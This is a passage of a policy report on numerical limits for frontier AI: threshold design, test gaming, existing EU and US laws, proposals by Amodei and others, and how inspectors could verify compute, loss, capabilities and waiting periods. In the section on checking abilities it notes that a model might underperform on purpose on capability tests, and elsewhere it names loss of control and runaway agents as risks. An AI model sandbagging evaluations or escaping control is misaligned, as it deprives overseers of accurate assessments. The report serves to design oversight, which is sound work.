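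Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50, so the average is still 30. Within that range, each unit of spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/40, which is worth 20/40 = 0.5 to the company that pays for it. The unit costs 1, so a company that considers only itself spends nothing. But it is worth 2.5 to the five companies together, and all would be better off if each spent the full 10.

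If research narrowed the range to between 25 and 35, each unit would be worth 20/10 = 2 to the company that paid for it, so cooperating would again be in each company's interest as long as the others cooperated. In this example, that requires a range narrower than 20. Better estimates of where danger begins could therefore help rivals cooperate, as well as showing how much margin a limit needs.

An agreed limit, such as a pretraining loss of 0.70, resembles the known threshold in these games because everybody can see where it is. But players can't move the threshold or cross it unharmed, whereas companies can renegotiate their limit or ignore it without necessarily being harmed. The true danger level remains uncertain, so the agreement has to penalize companies that pass the limit. In the uncertain version of the example, a company that holds back one unit saves 1 and loses 0.5 through the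 added danger. A penalty slightly above 0.5 would be enough to deter it, provided that it was sure to be caught.

This is encouraging, but the climate games differ from AI development in two other ways. The games add up everybody's contributions, so generous players can make up for a selfish one. In AI, a single reckless developer might cause a catastrophe, so an agreement among four out of five companies could provide much less than four fifths of the protection of an agreement among all five. Players also know that the threshold exists, whereas AI companies disagree about how dangerous their models are.

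### A line in the wrong place

Any fixed limit will probably be too strict or too loose, because nobody knows where danger begins, but it can still do less harm than imperfect judgment of each case. In the release example, the correct limit is 2%. Doubling it to 4% lets through models that harm society by up to 20 on average, and halving it to 1% blocks models that would have been worth up to 10. If the company decides for itself, it releases models that harm society by up to 180.

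Judging each case would always be better than using a misplaced limit if the judge were an impartial expert who knew each model's true risk. The strength of the objection that a limit may be misplaced therefore depends on whether the limit's error is larger than the error and bias of whoever would otherwise decide.

Koessler and colleagues discuss the related objection that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has so many uses that no developer could foresee all the consequences or should have to prevent them. They reply that the law already has to decide which consequences a person must answer for, and that regulators could do the same for AI by stating which effects count. They think a limit on developers is most justified when one event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible for it.

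Setting a limit also means choosing how much weight to give human lives, future generations and uncertainty. People will disagree about this, but companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues treat the difficulty of these choices as a reason to start the discussion early. That seems right, since people are likely to set a limit more fairly before anyone knows whose model it will stop.

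### Working up to the line, and around it

When a model's release depends on a test score, developers have a reason to improve the score instead of the model. They can do this without cheating. Suppose the limit is a hacking ability of 10 hours, a model's true ability is 11, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 10% of the true value. A single test then gives a result below 10 about 18% of the time. A developer that repeats the test ten times and reports the lowest score will pass about 87% of the time. The rule can prevent this by fixing the number of tests and requiring the developer to report every result. This is harder to prevent when a company judges its own case, because nobody has said beforehand which evidence counts.

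A developer may also treat a limit as permission, and stop working on safety once its model is just within it. Koessler and colleagues suggest several consequences short of a ban that could apply at lower levels of risk. Passing one level might require the developer to tell its board or the regulator, and passing another might require extra tests by outsiders or give the regulator a veto. The developer would then face a new burden at each step towards the final limit.

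Developers could also shift their efforts to whatever the limit leaves out. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss could push them towards reinforcement learning in this way. Limiting several capabilities at once reduces this problem, but the limits may allow different amounts of risk. If one limit allows a model to add one expected death a year through biology and another allows it to add 100 through hacking, a company will put its safety staff on biology, where it is closer to having to stop. Koessler and colleagues would therefore state the acceptable risk in the same units for every danger. They admit that a company could also divide its safety work sensibly by comparing risk estimates, without setting any limit.

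Neither approach is sure to catch a danger that nobody has listed. A person judging each case might notice it, which is an advantage of judgment, but they might also miss it, particularly if they work for the company and want to finish the review.

### False assurance

A model that passes a test can still be dangerous. Say there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test detects the ability 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After the model passes, the chance is

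0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

The test has removed most of the risk, but society in the release example should still refuse the release if the ability made a harm of 1,000 certain. A company that reported only that the model was "below the threshold" would hide this.

The most detailed criticism of this kind is *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote for a MIRI series whose contributors speak only for themselves. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, written between December 2023 and March 2025, and compared the companies' task to crossing a minefield. The companies have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those they can't detect yet. Collman and colleagues found that the frameworks did best on the first task and contained almost nothing about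 the third.

Collman and colleagues use persuasion as an example. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its policy's commitments because it didn't understand the danger well enough, but in the same policy it promised to make a compelling case that no danger outside its tests posed a substantial risk. They object that not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small. Anthropic could have justified leaving persuasion out by estimating that the risk was below some stated percentage, but none of the five frameworks described a process for producing such estimates.

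They also accuse the companies of treating test results as the most a model can do, when tests only show the minimum. They add words to several quotations from the frameworks to make this point. For example, where Google DeepMind described what it would do for models that pose severe risks, they add that these are the models the company *assesses* to pose them. They consider the petroleum industry more careful. It keeps a record of known risks, each with a plan or a manager's explicit acceptance, and uses accidents and near misses to find risks the record left out.

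Part of this criticism may be out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all replaced the versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed. The authors also expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with today's knowledge, so few limits that let development continue would satisfy them. But their objection to treating a passed test as proof of safety doesn't depend on that belief.

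Collman and colleagues want companies to publish more numbers, including a guess at the risks nobody has thought of, so that outsiders can dispute them. Their argument therefore doesn't support judging each case without numbers either. It fits with Koessler and colleagues' advice to treat risk estimates as one consideration among several, since publishing an unreliable estimate does little harm if people can see how uncertain it is.

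### Locking in a poor rule

A limit set early may preserve the mistakes of people who knew less. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required stronger protections for models with an ability that the company later decided didn't justify them. Kydland and Prescott's advice to make rules slow to change could make such mistakes last longer.

Koessler and colleagues suggest fixing the acceptable level of risk and letting developers decide how to meet it. Such a limit can stay the same while methods improve, and developers gain from inventing cheaper or better safeguards. But regulators need a lot of expertise to check each company's risk estimate, and may have to make their own. In Kaplow's terms, this approach has some of the costs of a standard, because somebody still has to examine every model in detail even though legislators fix the number in advance.

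If a limit lapses on its review date unless everyone agrees to renew it, developers that dislike it can wait for it to expire. Keeping it in force until everyone agrees on a replacement gives them a reason to help write a better one.

### What experts preferred in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked experts about many of these questions. The researchers invited 379 people, most of them from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. In September and October 2024, 166 of those invited took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey used "red line" to mean a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

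| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should pause if a model passes a capability threshold and they can't provide adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
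| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Passing a risk threshold should strictly rule out deployment | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These experts wanted limits that outsiders could check and that companies didn't set alone. They were less sure that decisions should follow automatically from a number. They supported pausing at a red line but were evenly split on a strict rule based on risk estimates, mainly because they thought such estimates were unreliable. One of the most divisive questions in the survey was whether capability thresholds should determine a pause in development.

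People in the private sector tended to disagree that compute thresholds should be used to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while others agreed (0.79). They were also less supportive of a requirement to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33 for others). The difference is unsurprising because private companies would bear most of the cost of such rules, but they also know more about how the rules would work in practice.

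The survey is weak evidence on whether to have thresholds at all, because it did not include that question. Schuett and colleagues admit that showing participants 98 statements about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable, and some participants questioned whether thresholds suit AI. Only about 115 people answered the later questions. The survey also took place before the threshold crossings and incidents of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

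### When each approach works better

Fixing a limit in advance is most valuable when a mistake can't be undone. If staff could halt the harm of 1,000 after a tenth of it had occurred, the loss would be 100, and society could accept a 20% probability of harm instead of 2%. It could then let more models through and learn from those that went wrong. This works only if people notice the harm quickly, which they didn't do in the Medicare case.

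A limit needs a measurement that two honest testers would roughly agree on, such as training compute or the number of days since a model finished training. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol don't meet this standard because they conflict. When the measurement is that poor, an informed judgment is probably better than a numerical limit, provided the person making it doesn't profit from the answer.

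Rapid progress makes a fixed number go out of date sooner, which favours judging each case, but it also leaves less time to judge each model, which favours rules. It therefore suits rules that people can apply quickly and replace often, such as a limit that holds for a year and is not loosened until its replacement is ready.

Close competition makes a company's own judgment less reliable, as when the threat of lost sales led it to raise its stopping point from 20% to 30%. Competition also makes a limit expensive to keep when rivals don't share it, so it is mainly a reason to set common limits. A company with a secure lead has less need of its own limit or a common one, because it can stop when its staff are worried without falling behind.

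For the most serious dangers, these conditions often conflict. Help with biological weapons could cause irreversible harm, and companies compete closely, but nobody can measure the danger well. A developer can still name the test and the outside assessors in advance, and commit to treating an unclear result as crossing the limit. The assessors then have to judge only what the evidence shows about the model, not whether doubt is a good enough reason to stop.

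## Can limits be made law and verified?

A developer that names its test and outside assessors in advance can still break that commitment. A law can make the commitment binding, provided someone can check whether the developer complies.

### What the law already requires

No AI law in the European Union, California or New York sets a capability level that a model may not exceed. The laws in all three places require developers to report to the authorities and assess the risks of their models. Only the European law also gives an authority the power to stop anything, and that power applies to the European market rather than to training.

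Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have experts test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

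The figure of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore a trigger threshold. The Act's Code of Practice comes closer to a hard limit, because companies that sign it promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", and signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before release, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, which gives promises like those in the company policies some legal force. But the company may change its framework if it publishes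 the change and gives a reason.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. The ban was a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court would have had to decide afterwards what was unreasonable.

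The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York acts as recent and pending state laws that OpenAI wants Congress to write into federal law. Congress would then bar states from making their own rules (preemption). OpenAI also wants to strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) so that it can evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. Measuring self-improvement would be a step towards limiting it, but someone would still have to set the limit.

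| | Duties to report | Duties to assess | Power to stop | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and serious incidents | Test the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission can restrict or recall a model in Europe | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Assess catastrophic risks under the company's own framework | None | $1 million per violation |
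| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Assess catastrophic risks under the company's own framework | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. A Californian fine of $1 million would hardly deter a company that expects to earn billions from a release.

The reporting duties also have gaps. SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or an increase in catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered the Medicare break-in, which hurt nobody as far as anyone knows. The law also counts a model as frontier only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less. If Anthropic counts its training compute as the law does, the law doesn't require it to report on some models that advanced the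 frontier.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests avoiding this by regulating companies instead of models. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing, whatever the size of its models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends compute thresholds partly because they exempt small companies, universities and individual researchers. A threshold for annual spending would exempt them too, and better algorithms would weaken it more slowly.

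### Proposals for a power to stop

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. He called for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models after mandatory tests like those for aircraft and medicines. As InfoCom reported, he limited this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

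His November essay goes further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government bodies or licensed outsiders would run the mandatory tests, and the rules would cover training and internal use as well as release. The last of his five principles ties the pace of development to progress in safety. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI explains that Amodei would have an agency such as CAISI set capability thresholds instead of capping computing power, and have it block models that pass those thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

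This settles two of the six parts of a hard limit: what must stop and who decides. The essay gives no threshold values and leaves the agency to choose the quantity, the test and the condition for continuing. The preference for capability over compute makes sense for a company whose models are efficient enough to stay under a compute cap. But to block a training run before there is a model to test, the agency would have to extrapolate from the previous model or use compute instead.

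President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments can endanger the public. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November also relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, and Diario TI notes that the proposal gives government no specific role.

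Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than its chief executive's essays. The progressive news site Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as saying that the company has supported only one federal bill. That draft, from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He has promised to make such legislation a top priority, so whether Anthropic backs a strong bill in the new Congress will be a fair test of his sincerity.

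Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Common Dreams doesn't mention a test for when a system surpasses people, so in this report's terms the ban is a red line. The pause is closer to a hard limit, but an unusual one, because Congress has to meet the condition for lifting it and developers can't earn permission to continue by making their models safer.

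The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests a milder consequence than a halt. Experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would offer it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building applications. This would cost companies less and so be easier for them to accept, but a company that valued the research enough could decline the incentives.

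In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, used the UN General Assembly to call for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. They suggested examples, such as banning AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left governments to choose the red lines. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it postponed the hard question of how to recognise a violation.

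Britain's new proposal comes too late for that deadline. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: people must be able to notice problems and intervene, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to assess the companies, and the public must benefit. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

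These are principles rather than limits. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* says the plan would set internationally agreed bounds on acceptable risk without halting development, but is not yet binding. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter from the institute warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If that is right, nobody yet knows what condition a developer should have to meet before exceeding a limit.

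China has put more of its effort into responding to incidents. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the dangers officials must prepare for. The country grades emergencies on a four-level scale from "general" to "particularly major", and more serious events involve higher levels of government. This makes monitoring with gradual response part of public administration. It could speed up the reaction to an attack by runaway agents, but it doesn't stop anyone from training them.

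### How an inspector would check compute and loss

Each kind of limit needs different evidence, and a developer could falsify each in its own way.

To check a limit on training compute, an inspector would work through four steps:

1. List the chips that the company owns or rents, and compare the list with the chip makers' sales records.
2. Collect the logs that show what each chip ran and for how long.
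3. Pick out the jobs that belong to the training run and add up their operations.
4. Check that all the logged jobs together account for all the chips' working time.

In the European Commission's worked example, an Nvidia H100 performed about 490 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 57 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 50,000 chips. The chips alone would use around 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A company would struggle to hide that much activity, so it would more likely lie about its purpose. It could log part of the training as work for customers, or split the run between rented data centres so that no single inspector visits them all.

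Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a detailed scheme for such checks in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would record the chip-hours, user, model, data and type of work for every job, and publish how much of their compute goes to improving capabilities. An independent auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

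They aim to limit the share of compute that a company spends on capability research. In the example in the AI Futures Project's shorter version, this share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. The researchers roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, which they think is probably not enough by itself. If the claimed 6% error is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

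Verifying pretraining loss takes much less bookkeeping. The inspector runs the base model on a secret text and calculates the loss in bits per byte. However, the developer could hand over an earlier, weaker copy of the model. To prevent this, the developer could save the weights at regular intervals during training and deposit a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector would then choose one interval at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result matched the next copy.

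If there were 1,000 intervals, rerunning one would take about 0.1% of the whole run's compute. Large clusters don't always produce identical results, so the rerun would rarely match exactly, and the parties would have to agree on a tolerance. The inspector would also need to see how the developer turned the base model into the finished one, in case the developer continued pretraining but called it something else.

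### How an inspector would check abilities and waiting periods

To test a model's capabilities, inspectors need the strongest version of the model, without its training to refuse dangerous requests, as well as the developer's best tools and plenty of time. Astra needed 29 hours and up to 64 helper agents to attack a browser, so a company could comply with a request for access and still get a low score by limiting inspectors to one agent for one day.

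A developer could also submit a version other than the one its staff use. The inspector can guard against this by comparing fingerprints again, or by sending the same questions to both versions without warning. The inspector will find it harder to rule out that the developer trained the model on similar tests, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Because the proof of compliance is a low score, a capability limit is the hardest of the four to verify.

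Verifying a waiting period requires records of when the developer finished training the model and which jobs used the model afterwards. A developer could start the period early by declaring training finished, then training the model for another month and calling it "polishing". It could also use the model for capability research during the period and log the work as safety research.

Random checks would catch a developer that did this on a large scale. Suppose 2% of the compute logged as safety work was really capability work. If an inspector examined 150 jobs, chosen at random in proportion to their chip-hours, the chance of finding at least one false entry would be about 95% (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Splitting the forbidden work into many small jobs wouldn't help the developer, because its share of the chip-hours would stay the same. But the inspector has to recognise a false entry, which is difficult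 when so much research contributes to both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen think their compute records could also be used to verify waiting periods.

No government inspector has the routine access these checks require. Outside evaluators to whom the companies have given some access come closest.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can compare what a company reports with what its staff see every day. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit such evaluators. His model is banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks.

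Anthropic's three different agreements with METR in the autumn of 2026 show how much depends on the terms.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the company's claims about misalignment, 20 October | Only the internal version of the risk report | It could veto publication or cut any part, but did neither |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research, 5 November | Internal data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff | It could cut non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |
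| Embedded evaluation, from October | Almost as much as the company's own risk staff, except model architecture | It can require narrow cuts, but can't veto findings |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the first piece of work as fairly lightweight. They say Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes, mostly to wording, and that they expected better terms in future. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported the new arrangement in mid-October.

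For its November assessment, METR negotiated the right to always disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether a finding depended significantly on them (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, though Infobae reports that METR thinks the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

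A regulator could close most of that gap without publishing any secrets. Bank supervisors see confidential accounts and have a legal duty not to reveal them. If METR could give its full evidence to a public agency under similar rules, the public would still have to trust someone, but it would no longer have to rely only on a group the company had invited.

The larger difference from banking is that METR can't make Anthropic do anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Under Anthropic's policy, the company decides whether they had. A bank supervisor who disagreed with a bank on a comparable question could order it to hold more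 capital.

In his commentary on Amodei's essay, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says neither gives them fully "employee-like" access. He attributes this to intellectual property, which makes access expensive and annoying even for a company with no misconduct to hide. A legal right of access would help, because evaluators would no longer have to bargain for each document. It would also apply to rivals, so a company that gave access would not be alone in risking its secrets.

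### Controlling the chips

Evaluators can only watch computers they know about. Another approach is to control the supply of chips needed for training, so that the limit is physically difficult to break.

In Mint, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, describe the "hardwired pause", a proposal from a larger group of researchers. Governments would halt the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that run approved models quickly but aren't practical for training new ones. One way to make such a chip is to build a particular model's design and weights into it. As production of these chips grew, governments would phase out the older chips.

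Chips that can run only one model already exist, but few people want them because a better model comes out every few months. If nobody could train better models, these chips would stay useful for years. The public could keep the benefits of existing AI and companies could keep earning money from it, so a pause that allowed these chips would be easier to live with than one that switched off data centres.

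The proposal depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. The machines that print the finest circuits are made only by the Dutch company ASML, which relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also sees the supply chain as a significant source of leverage, although its author is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries.

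Chips already in use are a bigger problem than new ones. The Berkeley professors accept that it may be impossible to detect a small model being trained on a single computer. But they argue that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to pretend throughout that the chips were doing something else. Governments would need a thorough census of existing chips before they could rely on detecting such an effort.

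The professors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose training a dangerous model would take 300,000 chips today. If efficiency tripled each year, the same model would take about 1,200 chips after five years and five chips after ten. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would take three chips after five years. A pause would probably slow these gains, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But if the gains continued at near the recent pace, chip controls would delay such a model by years rather than decades.

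They would also require the United States and China to cooperate and to admit inspectors to their chip factories. The professors point out that countries would be playing a repeated game, so a government tempted to cheat would have to weigh the immediate gain against the collapse of the agreement. They also propose internationally governed research centres where scientists could still use training chips for declared work. Those centres would need very good inspectors, because they would hold the equipment the agreement was meant to remove.

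Existing American controls have the narrower purpose of keeping advanced chips away from China. Amodei wants to tighten them and cut off China's remote access to data centres abroad. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, so governments can affect chip supply quickly. Doing so for a shared pause, with China's agreement, would be a very different task.

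### Who would write the rules, and who would check the regulator?

Critics of these proposals often suspect that the largest companies would benefit most. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who thinks regulation designed for laboratories with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and keep out new competitors.

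Amodei answers that the law would apply only to frontier companies. This protects a small company that builds on other people's models, but not one about to catch up with the leaders, since the rules would reach it just as it became a serious competitor. Lawfare notes that startups also dispute whether exemptions for companies with revenue below $500 million spare them the costs of compliance. A published numerical limit is at least harder for incumbents to turn to their advantage than an agency's general discretion. Capture could be worse under the hardwired pause, because the owners of approved models would face no new rivals. The Berkeley professors concede that governments would have to regulate these owners as monopolies.

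Capture could also make the rules too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a model will become dangerous, so approving models one by one would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Unreliable tests are also a problem for any capability limit. They matter less for limits on compute or chips, which don't require anyone to judge a model's intentions.

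Le Pogam also objects that one regulator would become a single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a little unfair, because Amodei asked in his June essay for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But the concern is serious when a government could use the regulator's power to punish a company it disliked.

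Under Amodei's plan, states could pass stricter laws, and people harmed by a model could sue its developer even if the developer had followed every rule. These features protect the public from a regulator that is too lax, but they don't help a company whose model a federal agency has blocked by mistake or out of spite. That company would need published thresholds, written reasons, a second laboratory to repeat the test and a quick appeal to a court. If the suspected harm is irreversible, the model should stay blocked during the appeal.

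### Would rivals abroad overtake?

American law can't bind Chinese companies directly, and many people in Washington fear that a slowdown would give them the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated, because Chinese laboratories gain a lot from following American ones. They train on the output of American models, copy proven methods, and sometimes obtain secrets. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow.

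Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American lead is 6.5 months and the law delays American companies by three months. If Chinese companies aren't delayed, the lead falls to 3.5 months. If they are delayed half as long as the Americans, it falls to 5 months. The United States stays ahead in both cases, but it would eventually lose its lead if the same delay happened every year.

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to reduce the US lead somewhat, while a rule that only delays releases would probably preserve it, since Chinese companies would also get the new models later. However, delaying releases doesn't address the risks of internal use.

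The estimate of six or seven months may also be too high. Freedom Bunker mentions an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from early November, scores only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing two months earlier. One index is weak evidence, but if the gap is much smaller than estimated, there is less room for a slowdown.

Even a reliable measurement might not settle the argument over regulation. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the demand to get further ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulation. A law could guard against this by stating in advance the required lead and how to measure it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with regulation at home may be good, although the group's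 own long-term plan puts international coordination first.

### Reports written to satisfy the form

A company can meet every reporting duty and still tell the regulator little. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy the public reads may therefore contain promises the state can't enforce. Having two documents isn't evidence of bad faith, since a company has good reason to promise less where it can be fined.

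Independent audits are the usual remedy, and both Amodei and thezvi want them. An auditor who checks only whether the report covers every required topic will miss a well-written evasion. The law could require material that is harder to polish, such as complete test transcripts, the number of runs, compute logs and the results that the company decided not to count. It could also rely on employees to report dangers. SB 53 already protects certain staff who do so, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

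These measures work best when the law also defines which results are too dangerous. Otherwise, a company can comply by accurately reporting a worrying score and explaining why it went ahead.
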